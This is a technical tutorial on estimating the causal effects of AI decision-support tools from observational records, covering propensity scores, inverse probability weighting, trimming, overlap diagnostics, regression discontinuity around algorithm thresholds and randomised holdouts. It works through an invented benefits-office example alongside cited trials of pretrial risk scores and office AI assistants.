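# Auditing AI-driven decisions with propensity-score trimming and doubly robust estimation when treated and control groups barely overlap

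## Estimating what a deployed AI system changed, from records alone

Causal inference from observational data estimates what a treatment, policy or tool changed when nobody assigned it at random. Much of it developed in epidemiology and economics to answer questions such as whether quitting smoking makes people gain weight or whether job training raises earnings. An auditor of a deployed AI system faces the same kind of problem. Staff at a hospital, bank or welfare office use the system on some cases and not on others, and later someone asks whether decisions got better. The auditor has records of what each case looked like, whether staff used the AI on it, and how it turned out, but not of how it would have turned out had staff made the other choice.

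Comparing the two groups of cases directly is usually misleading, because the cases that go through the AI differ from the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for trials of AI tools, lists several reasons why AI use and better performance can occur together even when the AI had no effect. The people who adopt the AI may differ from those who do not, they may be more motivated, or the organisation may have changed something else at the same time.

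Analysts correct for differences between the cases that went through the AI and those that did not by reweighting the cases or by predicting outcomes with a regression model. A *doubly robust* estimator combines both corrections. These methods need some cases of every kind in each group. Where staff used the AI on nearly all cases of one kind and almost none of another, the result depends on a few unusual cases. Analysts often respond by *trimming*, or discarding cases whose chance of going through the AI was too close to 0 or 1. Trimming makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate then describes the AI's effect only on the remaining cases.

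### When an experiment is out of reach

Randomly choosing which cases go through the AI would remove most of the difficulty, because the two groups would then be alike on average in everything, recorded or not. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends considering experiments first, since it is fairly easy to control who gets access to a digital tool and when. It allows for quasi-experimental methods, which construct a comparison group statistically, where an organisation has already rolled out a tool without planning an experiment. AI systems tend to produce detailed data, which helps in building that group.

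Experiments have become harder to run as AI use spreads. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had open-source software developers submit tasks and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Its second round, begun in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment lost tasks on which AI probably helped most. Developers returning from the first round took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR judged the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and plans to pursue alternatives, including observational data.

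DWP (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, had to evaluate Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, without randomisation. The 3,549 licences went to volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues. DWP surveyed 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, then used regression to adjust for demographics, job role and attitudes to AI. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. All the outcomes were self-reported, nobody had taken measurements before the trial, and DWP acknowledged that bias from voluntary uptake and unobserved differences might remain. Staff keen enough to ask for a licence may also overestimate the time it saves. Attributing the full 19 minutes to Copilot therefore depends on assumptions that the survey data cannot settle.

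### An invented benefits office

Those assumptions are easier to see in an invented example, where the truth is known. Caseworkers at a benefits office decide 10,000 claims and may consult an AI assistant on any of them. They use it on almost all simple claims, half of the middling ones and hardly any complex ones.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Decided with AI | Decided without AI | Wrong decisions without AI | Wrong decisions with AI |
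|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4,000 | 3,600 (90%) | 400 | 10% | 6% |
| Middling | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 2,000 | 20% | 16% |
| Complex | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 1,960 | 30% | 40% |

In the invented office, the assistant lowers the error rate by 4 points on simple and middling claims and raises it by 10 points on complex ones. It is plausible that an assistant would help on some kinds of case and hurt on others. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered questions about food-stamp rules, some of them with suggestions presented as a chatbot's. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right, and those who saw suggestions that were 96–100% accurate scored 27 points higher. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. On easy questions,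 a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The net effect on any kind of question therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong on that kind. The example places the harm on complex claims by choice, whereas in the experiment wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions.

In a simple comparison of the two groups, the assistant appears to have cut the error rate by 13.8 percentage points. Of the 5,640 claims decided with it, 552, or 9.8%, were decided wrongly (216 simple, 320 middling and 16 complex). Of the 4,360 decided without it, 1,028, or 23.6%, were decided wrongly (40 simple, 400 middling and 588 complex).

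### The quantity the auditor is after

The standard explanation of what is wrong with that figure uses *potential outcomes*. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome claim $i$ would have with the AI and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome it would have without, each equal to 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The effect on that claim is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. A caseworker decides each claim either with the AI or without it, so one of the two terms is always missing, which is why *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes causal estimation as in a sense a missing-data problem.

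This notation assumes that "with the AI" means the same thing for every claim and that the handling of one claim does not change the outcome of another. If the assistant saves time on simple claims and caseworkers spend that time on complex ones, the AI has also improved the unassisted decisions, and $Y_i(0)$ no longer describes the outcome in an office without the AI.

Individual effects are out of reach, but averages may not be. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the auditor wants to estimate, and the usual choice is the *average treatment effect* (ATE), the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over the whole population of cases:

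$$\tau = E[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\,].$$

In the benefits office, if caseworkers had used the assistant on all 10,000 claims, 240 + 640 + 800 = 1,680 decisions would have been wrong, or 16.8%. If they had used it on none, 400 + 800 + 600 = 1,800 would have been wrong, or 18.0%. The true ATE is therefore a 1.2-point reduction in the error rate, less than a tenth of the apparent gain.

Most of the gap comes from the mix of claims. Simple claims make up 64% of the group decided with AI and 9% of the other group, while complex claims make up under 1% of the first and 45% of the second. Without the assistant, the claims that went through it would have had an error rate of 13.7%, against 23.6% for the rest. This difference accounts for 9.9 of the 13.8 points. The remaining 3.9 points are the reduction in the error rate that the assistant caused on the claims where caseworkers used it, nearly all of them simple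 or middling. The ATE is smaller still because it covers all claims, one in five of which are complex, and the assistant raises the error rate on those.

### What has to hold before the records can answer

The auditor does not know the last two columns of the table. She sees only the rate at which decisions went wrong in each group, and she can treat those rates as potential outcomes under two conditions.

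*Unconfoundedness* means that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, AI use is unrelated to the potential outcomes. In the office, it holds if caseworkers' choices within each kind of claim were unrelated to how error-prone the particular claim was. *Overlap* means that every kind of case has some chance of going through the AI and some chance of not doing so. Rosenbaum and Rubin called the two conditions together strongly ignorable treatment assignment. Both hold by design in a well-run randomised trial, but in records they are assumptions about how people behaved. *Three routes to one answer* (Karim, 2026), a tutorial for applied researchers, notes that overlap can be partly checked, while no test on the data alone can confirm unconfoundedness.

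Overlap is a statement about the *propensity score*, the probability that a case goes through the AI given its recorded characteristics $X$:

$$e(X) = P(Z=1 \mid X),$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a case handled with the AI and 0 otherwise. The scores in the office are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.02. Real records have dozens of fields, so that hardly any two cases match on all of them, and this is where the score earns its place. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if both conditions hold given all the recorded characteristics, they also hold given the score alone. Cases with equal scores and different treatment can then act as controls for each other, even if their characteristics differ. Outside a randomised experiment nobody knows the true scores, and the analyst has to estimate them, often with a logistic regression of AI use on the recorded characteristics.

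### Reweighting, and predicting

*Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) gives each case a weight of one over the probability of the treatment it received. Caseworkers decided only one simple claim in ten without the assistant, so each of those 400 claims counts ten times and together they stand in for all 4,000. With $\hat e(X_i)$ as the estimated score and $N$ as the number of cases, the estimate is

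$$\hat\tau_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{\frac{Z_i Y_i}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-Z_i)\,Y_i}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right\}.$$

Among cases with characteristics $X$, a share $e(X)$ goes through the AI, and under unconfoundedness those cases have the same average $Y(1)$ as the others. The average of $ZY$ is therefore $e(X)$ times the average of $Y(1)$, so dividing by $e(X)$ recovers the average of $Y(1)$. Overlap matters because this division is undefined where $e(X)$ is zero.

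For the claims decided with AI, the formula gives 216/0.9 + 320/0.5 + 16/0.02 = 240 + 640 + 800 = 1,680. For those decided without it, the formula gives 40/0.1 + 400/0.5 + 588/0.98 = 400 + 800 + 600 = 1,800. Dividing each total by 10,000 and subtracting the second from the first gives the true ATE, a reduction of 1.2 percentage points.

*Outcome regression* starts from the outcomes instead. The analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from recorded characteristics for cases with the AI, $\hat\mu_1(X)$, and another for cases without it, $\hat\mu_0(X)$. She then uses both models on every case, including those that the models were not fitted to, and averages the difference:

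$$\hat\tau_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\right\}.$$

With a separate error rate for each kind of claim, the estimate is (4,000 × −4 + 4,000 × −4 + 2,000 × 10)/10,000 = −1.2 points, the same answer. A common shortcut is to let error rates differ between the kinds of claim but assume that the assistant shifts all of them by the same amount. Ordinary least squares then estimates a reduction of 3.6 points, three times the true figure. The fit relies mostly on the middling claims, where both groups are large, and hardly at all on the complex ones. The assumption of a uniform effect hides how the effect differs between them.

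IPW relies on a model of the propensity scores, and regression relies on a model of the outcomes. With good overlap, the two methods tend to agree. Karim applied both to 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit, with estimated scores between 0.044 and 0.759. Regression put the average weight gain from quitting at 3.27 kg, and IPW put it at 3.19 kg. *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (Yang, Thomas and Li, 2026) simulated worsening overlap with 500 subjects, about 40% of them treated, and a true effect of 1. The root mean squared error of IPW, roughly its typical error, rose from 0.19 to 1.04 even though the propensity model was correct. The error of regression rose only from 0.10 to 0.14 with a correct model, but from 0.40 to 1.09 with one variable entered in the wrong form, and an auditor seldom knows whether her model is correct.

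### Forty claims with a weight of fifty

Both calculations for the benefits office came out exactly right because the example has no noise. Real records are noisy, and the noise would affect the estimates most through the 40 complex claims decided with AI. Each has a propensity score of 0.02 and therefore a weight of 50. Together they make up 0.7% of the claims decided with AI but carry 2,000 of that group's 10,000 units of weight, or a fifth.

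Each wrong decision among those 40 adds half a percentage point to the estimated error rate with AI. The example has 16 wrong decisions, but if the assistant's true error rate on complex claims is 40%, chance alone will typically move that count by about three in either direction. With the other 9,960 claims unchanged, 13 wrong decisions would give an estimated benefit of 2.7 points, while 19 would lead the auditor to report that the assistant made decisions worse by 0.3 points. Using regression to estimate a separate error rate for each kind of claim does not help, because the same 40 decisions would determine the predicted rate for all 2,000 complex claims.

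### Missing comparisons and unrecorded differences

The office has *weak overlap*, meaning that every kind of claim has some chance of going either way, but some scores are very close to 0 or 1. A larger sample would eventually help, since 2% of a million complex claims is still 20,000. With *structural non-overlap*, where the score is exactly 0 or 1 for some kinds of case, more data does not help. DWP gave no Copilot licences to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, so its trial provides no evidence of how Copilot affects their work, and any figure for them would be extrapolated from head-office staff. Karim advises checking overlap before choosing an estimator, because no estimator can supply a comparison that is missing from the data.

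Trimming is a response to this kind of failure. A rule that drops cases with scores below 0.05 removes all 2,000 complex claims, including those with weights of 50. The estimate becomes much steadier, but it now describes only the 8,000 simple and middling claims. Yang and colleagues recommend shifting to a population with adequate overlap when overlap is poor, and this is sensible for many purposes. In the office, however, trimming also removes the only claims on which the assistant does harm.

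Trimming does not correct for unrecorded differences between claims, because the propensity score is calculated from the records. Suppose that half of the middling claims came with tidy paperwork and half with messy paperwork, a difference the records do not show. Caseworkers used the assistant on 60% of the tidy claims and 40% of the messy ones. Suppose also that the assistant had no effect, and that 8% of tidy claims and 28% of messy ones went wrong with or without it. The records would then show an error rate of 16% with the AI and 20% without, the same figures as in the table, where the 4-point gain was real. Stricter trimming would not help, because every middling claim has a recorded score of 0.5, midway between the extremes, and a trimming rule would keep all 4,000 of them. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, a guide to such analyses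 in health research, conclude that investigators should treat effects estimated from observational data as hypotheses.

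## Deciding what counts as treatment, and whether any comparison exists

Whether the records contain a usable comparison depends on what the auditor means by "with the AI". In the benefits office, it has so far meant that a caseworker opened the assistant while deciding a claim. Suppose the assistant also calculates a risk score from the recorded data and flags every claim above a fixed threshold for an extra paperwork check, which the caseworker can order or not. The auditor could then study the effect of the office having the assistant, of a caseworker opening it, of the flag, or of the check. Each of these treatments has its own estimand and possible controls.

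| Treatment | What the estimate describes | Possible controls | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office has the assistant | The effect of the system as staff actually use it | Other offices, or the same office earlier | Few offices, and other changes at the same time |
| A caseworker opens it | The effect of using it on a claim | Similar claims that staff decided without it | Weak overlap, and staff choose when to use it |
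| The assistant flags the claim | The effect of the recommendation | Similar claims without a flag | Structural non-overlap |
| The caseworker orders the check | The effect of the check, whatever prompted it | Similar claims without a check | Unrecorded reasons for ordering it |

### Having the assistant, opening it, and acting on it

If the treatment is having the assistant, all 10,000 claims count as treated, including the 4,360 on which nobody opened it. The office made 1,580 wrong decisions and would have made 1,800 without the assistant, so having it cut the error rate by 2.2 points. That is almost twice the 1.2-point ATE of opening it on every claim, because caseworkers rarely open it on complex claims, where it does harm. On the 5,640 claims where they did open it, the reduction was 3.9 points. With $\tau(X)$ as the average effect of opening the assistant on claims with characteristics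 $X$, the three figures are

$$E[e(X)\tau(X)]=-2.2,\qquad E[\tau(X)]=-1.2,\qquad \frac{E[e(X)\tau(X)]}{E[e(X)]}=-3.9.$$

A manager deciding whether to renew the licence needs the 2.2-point figure, but one who wants to make the assistant compulsory needs the 1.2-point figure and would be badly misled by the 3.9-point figure.

Controls for the 2.2-point figure have to come from other offices, or from the same office before the assistant arrived, so an audit of a single office has one treated unit however many claims the office decides. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe a similar study in which Albright examined Kentucky court records around a 2011 law that made judges take more account of a pretrial risk score. Judges became more lenient overall, but the scores had little or no effect on decisions about high-risk defendants,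 or about Black defendants in general. Liu and colleagues also warn that organisations often introduce such tools alongside other reforms, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

When the treatment is opening the assistant, the controls can come from the same office, but the auditor needs to know who opened it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which researchers randomised whether a team had access to a risk algorithm. Managers strongly encouraged teams to consult it but did not require them to. Discussion notes contained the algorithm's score in at least 73% of the instances where it was available, and some teams probably looked at the score without writing it down. The experiment estimates the effect of access, so the gaps in the notes do not affect the estimate. An auditor who defined treatment as use, and read every blank note as non-use,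 would count an unknown number of treated cases as controls.

Using the assistant may also mean something different in the fiftieth week than in the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that past trials have ignored how people adapt to an algorithm as they see more of it, and define estimands that account for this adaptation. In an audit, $Y_i(1)$ may therefore depend on how long the caseworker has had the assistant, and an average over the first three months may not describe the following year.

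If the treatment is the extra check, the estimand no longer includes the AI's effect. The auditor learns what checks achieve, but to say what the assistant changed, she must also estimate how many checks it caused. Overlap is usually better with this definition, since caseworkers order some checks without a flag and skip some with one. But their reasons for doing so may not be in the records. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in a study of pretrial release in Utah by collecting all the information the judges had. The judges decided from files, without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement. They used a language model's internal representations to adjust for the content of the statements. The researchers could not have done the same in an office where caseworkers also phone claimants.

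### Why a flagged claim has no control

The flag is the treatment that many people would think of first, and the records say least about it. A risk score is a fixed function of the recorded data. With $s(X)$ as the score and $c$ as the threshold, the flag is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(X)\ge c\\ 0 & \text{if } s(X)<c,\end{cases}$$

so the probability of a flag given $X$ is exactly 1 above the threshold and exactly 0 below it. This is structural non-overlap across the whole caseload. If the threshold is 0.7, there is no unflagged claim with a score of 0.8. Liu and colleagues make the same point about predictive systems generally: causal inference needs some randomness in who receives the treatment, and a deterministic prediction has none.

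Large weights, the usual warning sign of poor overlap, are also missing. A claim with a score of 0.8 was certain to be flagged, so its inverse probability weight is 1, the smallest possible. If the auditor uses the true probabilities, all 10,000 claims have a weight of 1 and the IPW estimate will look stable. The estimate is still meaningless, because the flagged claims represent only themselves, not the unflagged claims.

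An audit can also appear to have overlap because its data are incomplete. Suppose the assistant reads the claimant's covering letter, but the auditor's spreadsheet omits it. The auditor will then find pairs of claims with identical rows, one flagged and one not. The assistant treated them differently because their letters differed, and whatever it found in the letters may also help predict whether a claim goes wrong. If so, the apparent overlap comes from omitting a confounder, which can bias the estimated effect of the flag.

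Some systems, however, choose their recommendations partly at random, for instance to learn which ones work. If the log includes the probabilities, the auditor has real overlap. Otherwise, she needs to find variation elsewhere.

### Claims close to the threshold

Claims that score 0.69 and 0.71 are probably much alike, yet the assistant flags only one of them. *Regression discontinuity* designs compare cases on either side of such a cut-off. They are simple when the cut-off applies to one number that drives the decision. But a machine-learning system may take hundreds of inputs, which makes the boundary between flagged and unflagged cases a complicated surface that is hard to draw.

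Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, found a way to use the whole boundary without having to locate it. (The 2024 version has the title *Algorithm as Experiment*.) Let $A(x)$ be the probability that the algorithm recommends treatment for a case with inputs $x$, which is 0 or 1 if the algorithm is deterministic. They replace the ordinary propensity score with an *approximate propensity score*, the average of $A$ over a shrinking ball $B_\delta$ of radius $\delta$ around the case:

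$$p(x)=\lim_{\delta\to 0}\,\frac{1}{|B_\delta|}\int_{B_\delta}A(u)\,du,$$

where $|B_\delta|$ is the volume of the ball.

The score $p(x)$ is 1 well inside the flagged region, where every nearby point is also flagged, and 0 well inside the unflagged region. On a smooth boundary between them, half the ball lies on each side, so $p(x)=0.5$. Narita and Yata proved that the effect of the recommendation at a point can be recovered from the data only where this score is strictly between 0 and 1, provided that average outcomes and treatment rates change smoothly across the boundary.

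In practice the radius is small but not zero, and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Rescale every input to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that one radius makes sense for all of them.
2. For each case, draw many random points from the ball around it and run the algorithm on each. The share that the algorithm flags is the case's approximate score.
3. Discard every case with a share of exactly 0 or 1.
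4. On the remaining cases, regress the final decision $D$ on the recommendation $R$ and the approximate score. Then regress the outcome $Y$ on the predicted decision and the approximate score. The coefficient on the predicted decision is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat with several radii and see whether the answer moves.

Suppose the office's assistant used only the amount claimed and flagged claims more than 1 standard deviation above the mean. With a radius of 0.1, a claim at 1.03 standard deviations has a ball running from 0.93 to 1.13. Of the ball's width of 0.2, 0.13 lies above 1, so the claim's score is 0.65. A claim at 1.2 has a score of 1 and drops out. If the amounts follow a bell curve, about 480 of the 10,000 claims remain.

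The last two regressions are *two-stage least squares*, a standard method that uses one variable (here the recommendation) as a source of nearly random variation in another (the decision). Among claims with the same approximate score, it is nearly random which side of the boundary a claim fell on.

The estimate covers only claims near the threshold where the recommendation changed the decision, so it leaves out claims the caseworker would have checked anyway. It could help the office decide whether to move the threshold a little, but it doesn't measure the effect of flags on claims with a score of 0.99, where an auditor may well expect flags to matter most.

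The method also assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. That could fail in the office if a flag delays a claim or makes the caseworker read it more carefully without ordering a check. Narita and Yata offer an alternative that avoids this assumption by regressing the outcome directly on the recommendation and the approximate score. This estimates the effect of the flag, and the flag is often what an organisation can change.

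Two practical problems could rule the method out. The auditor needs to run the version of the algorithm that was live at the time on made-up inputs, and a vendor may not allow it. Staff may also have moved cases across the threshold on purpose. Liu and colleagues cite qualitative research in child welfare in which caseworkers manipulated an algorithm's inputs to get the result they wanted. If benefits staff did this, claims just above and just below the threshold would no longer be alike.

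Narita and Yata applied their estimator to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated by a formula. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. The estimate fell to 3.25 more when they used eligibility for the funding as the source of variation but did not control for the approximate score. With that control, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and they concluded that the money had little or no effect on hospital activity. Most of the apparent benefit seems to have come from differences between the hospitals that qualified and those that did not.

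### Using the discretion of staff

The boundary is no help for claims far below the threshold. But caseworkers order checks on some of those claims without a flag, and this gives the auditor overlap in the check even though she has none in the flag. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, builds on this idea. She treats a recommendation as an encouragement, something that changes outcomes only by changing what the human decides. The effect of a flag on claims with characteristics $x$ then splits into two parts:

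$$\underbrace{P(D=1\mid R=1,x)-P(D=1\mid R=0,x)}_{\text{how far a flag changes checking}}\;\times\;\underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid x]}_{\text{what a check achieves}}$$

Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes with and without the check. The auditor can estimate the effect of a check by comparing claims that had one with claims that didn't. For claims that the assistant never flags, the only unknown is the probability that caseworkers would have ordered a check had they seen a flag, and she can bound that probability.

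Suppose that caseworkers already check 10% of one kind of unflagged claim, and that a check lowers the error rate by 20 points. If a flag never makes a check less likely, flagging these claims would raise the checking rate to somewhere between 10% and 100%, so it would lower the error rate by 0 to 18 points. If caseworkers check 60% of claims just above the threshold, and the auditor is willing to assume that they would check flagged claims further down at a rate within 10 points of that, the range narrows to 8 to 12 points. Earlier methods extrapolated outcomes into the region without overlap, which generally requires stronger assumptions.

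The weak point is the estimate of what a check achieves, which assumes that the caseworkers' choices are unconfounded. Caseworkers' discretion creates the overlap, but the cases where they use it are also the most likely to differ in unrecorded ways, since a caseworker who orders a check without a flag has usually noticed something. Zhou acknowledges this and tests how much hidden selection her results could withstand. Her main application uses court data from Cook County, Illinois, on whether judges released defendants under supervision with electronic monitoring. The recorded characteristics were age, the category of the most serious charge and the risk scores, which is much less than a judge knows.

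Zhou also assumes that the way people respond to recommendations stays fixed, and says that this assumption best suits small changes to an existing system. If the office started flagging three times as many claims, its caseworkers might well start ignoring the flags.

### Bounds from a trial of an earlier model

Sometimes an organisation has run a randomised trial of a model that it has since replaced. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses the old trial to bound the new model's effect. Nobody in the trial saw the new model's predictions, but the researcher can run the new model on the old cases to see what it would have predicted.

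The bounds come from assumptions about how predictions affect people. One is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Another is that people trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help more and its wrong ones do more harm. An optional assumption is that some predictions, such as deferring to the doctor, are neutral and lead to the same outcome whichever model makes them. This last assumption links the trial's control group to the new model.

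Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a radiology trial of three models whose precision (the share of their positive findings that are right) on a certain type of patient is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The new model's precision is 0.7. For a patient who has pneumonia, the new model and the two better models all predict pneumonia, while the weakest predicts bronchitis. Doctors would trust the new model a little less than the one at 0.8, so outcomes under the 0.8 model give an upper bound on outcomes under the new model. A correct prediction should lead to outcomes no worse than a wrong one, so outcomes under the weakest model give a lower bound. Where no trial arm supplies a bound, the researcher uses the best or worst possible outcome, which widens the range.

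The trial data can contradict these assumptions. If patients did better under a model that was wrong about them than under one that was right, correct predictions were not harmless. Passing this kind of test proves much less, because the assumptions are about individuals and future models, while the tests compare averages in one trial. The method also requires the right answer for every case and assumes that the prediction did not influence that answer. This fits diagnosis, where a later examination can settle what the patient had, but fits pretrial release poorly, because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Zhang and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only in a simulation based partly on real data.

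### Randomising whether the judge sees the score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided the overlap problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores arrested people on the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The scores come from age and eight or so facts about criminal history, and another set of rules turns them into a bail recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which were coming, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

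The treatment in this trial is showing the judge the risk score. Every defendant, high-risk or low-risk, had an even chance that the judge would see it, so the propensity score was 0.5 for everybody. The risk score was still a fixed function of the defendant's record, but this no longer mattered, because defendants whose scores were shown could be compared with similar defendants whose scores were withheld.

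Among the first 1,891 cases, judges released 74.4% of defendants on a signature alone when they saw the score and 74.8% when they did not. Later, 29.7% of the first group and 29.3% of the second missed a court date. Imai and colleagues concluded from these preliminary data that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour. They found suggestive evidence that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

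The same team's Utah trial covered 9,855 cases and randomised by defendant. Judges released 24% of defendants without cash bail when given a score and 18% when not, according to the counts in *Triage Score*. Where the PSA system recommended release without bail, judges still set cash bail about 72% of the time when they could see the recommendation and about 80% when they could not. An audit that treated the recommendation as the judge's decision would have misclassified most of these cases.

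Both trials estimate what changes when judges have the information, averaged over all the scores that came up, rather than what a high score does to a defendant compared with a low one. These estimates may also not carry over well to routine use. Liu and colleagues suggest that randomising access to the output for each decision may be the ideal trial, but note that it can make the information more noticeable than it would normally be. A judge might also learn from the printouts and apply the lesson to cases without one, which would shrink the measured difference (a later section covers this kind of interference).

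### Building the comparison in before deployment

The UK's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which prioritises experiments, lists three things an organisation can randomise: who gets access, when they get it, and who receives encouragement or training to use a system that everyone has. Randomising access lets an auditor estimate the effect of having the system. Randomising encouragement suits an organisation that cannot withhold the system, but by itself it shows only the effect of the encouragement. To estimate the effect of use, the auditor must also assume that encouragement changes outcomes only by changing use.

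If an experiment is ruled out, the guidance suggests designing the rollout so that a quasi-experiment is possible. An organisation can fix a cut-off in advance that determines who uses the system, or stagger its introduction so that some groups start later (a design covered in its own section below). Whatever the method, the evaluator should describe precisely what the comparison group received. In a benefits office, "business as usual" might mean an experienced caseworker with a checklist or older software that also flagged claims, and the estimated effect would depend on which it was.

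*Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a companion document on evaluation quality that the government updated in May 2026, notes that evaluation is easier when staff allocate an intervention at random or by a cut-off score. "Perfect" targeting can hinder evaluation because it leaves no equivalent comparison group. Anyone deploying AI should expect this problem. As the benefits office gets better at using its assistant only on claims where it helps, it handles fewer comparable claims without the assistant, so its records become less useful for estimating the assistant's effect.

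A *randomised holdout* is a cheap way to keep some comparison alive. The organisation leaves a small share of cases to chance and handles the rest as it likes. Suppose that the office had set up its software so that on one claim in ten, drawn at random, a coin toss decides whether the assistant opens automatically or stays unavailable. On the other nine, caseworkers choose as before. The probability that a complex claim goes through the assistant rises from 0.02 to

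$$0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.5=0.068,$$

and the weight on each such claim falls from 50 to about 15. The number of complex claims decided with the assistant rises from 40 to about 136. The typical chance error that these claims add to the estimated ATE falls from about 1.5 percentage points to about 0.8, without any need for trimming.

Among the 1,000 claims assigned by coin flip, the office would expect 174 wrong decisions, compared with 158 if caseworkers had chosen for themselves. The increase of 16 is small, but it would affect real claimants, so an organisation should take the design to an ethics review, as the guidance advises for designs that withhold a tool. *QPIE* notes that ethical objections are easier to answer when nobody yet knows whether the intervention works.

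The holdout is too small to estimate the effect reliably on its own. Comparing 500 claims with the assistant and 500 without gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, twice the true effect. But the holdout supplies comparisons that caseworkers' choices had almost eliminated from the other 9,000 claims. Because a coin toss decides AI use in the holdout, it cannot depend on the state of the paperwork or anything else missing from the records. If the holdout and the other claims produce very different estimates for the same kind of claim, the auditor has reason to suspect the estimate from the other claims. Narita and Yata's simulation is similar, with a random rule for a small segment of the population and a deterministic algorithm for everyone else. Their estimator uses both sources of variation and had smaller errors than the alternatives they tried.

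A holdout also requires a record of what actually happened. *Enough?* (2025), a critique of the idea that known propensity scores are sufficient for causal analysis, describes a common arrangement in technical systems. A model proposes an action with a known probability, and hand-written business rules then decide whether the action is safe to take. Even a complete log of those probabilities may not describe the treatment. In the office, a rule that turns off the assistant whenever a claim involves a child would override the coin toss on those claims. The log therefore needs separate fields for the result of the toss, what the caseworker saw, and what she did.

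## Measuring how far the two groups overlap

Once the auditor has chosen a treatment and estimated a propensity score for every case, she can measure overlap using only the scores and the record of which cases went through the AI. Because the diagnostics below don't use outcomes, she can run them first and choose her estimand and her rules for extreme cases before she knows which choices would make the system look better. The treatment here is again a caseworker opening the assistant.

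### Histograms and heavy weights

The first step is to plot the propensity scores of the two groups on one axis. In the data on smokers that Karim used, the curves for quitters and non-quitters lie almost on top of each other, and neither is concentrated near 0 or 1. At the benefits office, by contrast, claims decided with AI mostly score 0.90 or 0.50, and the others mostly score 0.50 or 0.02.

The 40 complex claims decided with AI are easy to miss on such a plot. Their bar is a ninetieth as tall as the bar for simple claims, and a smoothed curve would almost flatten it. A table of counts by score range or a logarithmic vertical axis makes them visible.

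Some analysts summarize the plot with the *overlapping coefficient*, the area that the two groups' score distributions share. In the office, it is 45%. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026) reports simulations in which nearly every method did poorly when the coefficient was low and all did well when it was high. The methods' performance differed most when it was around 60%.

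An empty stretch of the histogram may be structural non-overlap, for example because a rule barred the assistant from certain claims. It may also be what *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a random violation, which comes from chance or a poor propensity model. Perhaps nobody happened to use the assistant on those claims. The auditor can't tell which it is from the plot, and so has to find out how staff decided when to use the assistant. In the German breast-screening study audited later, some sets of radiologists provide no comparison.

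The largest weight in the AI group is 50. A single weight of 50 is only 0.5% of the group's total, but all 40 complex claims have it, so the heaviest 1% of claims account for 20% of the total. That share is more useful to report than the largest weight. In the other group, the largest weight is 10.

### The effective sample size

The *effective sample size* converts a set of unequal weights into the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

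$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If every outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ cases has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives $n_{\text{eff}}$.

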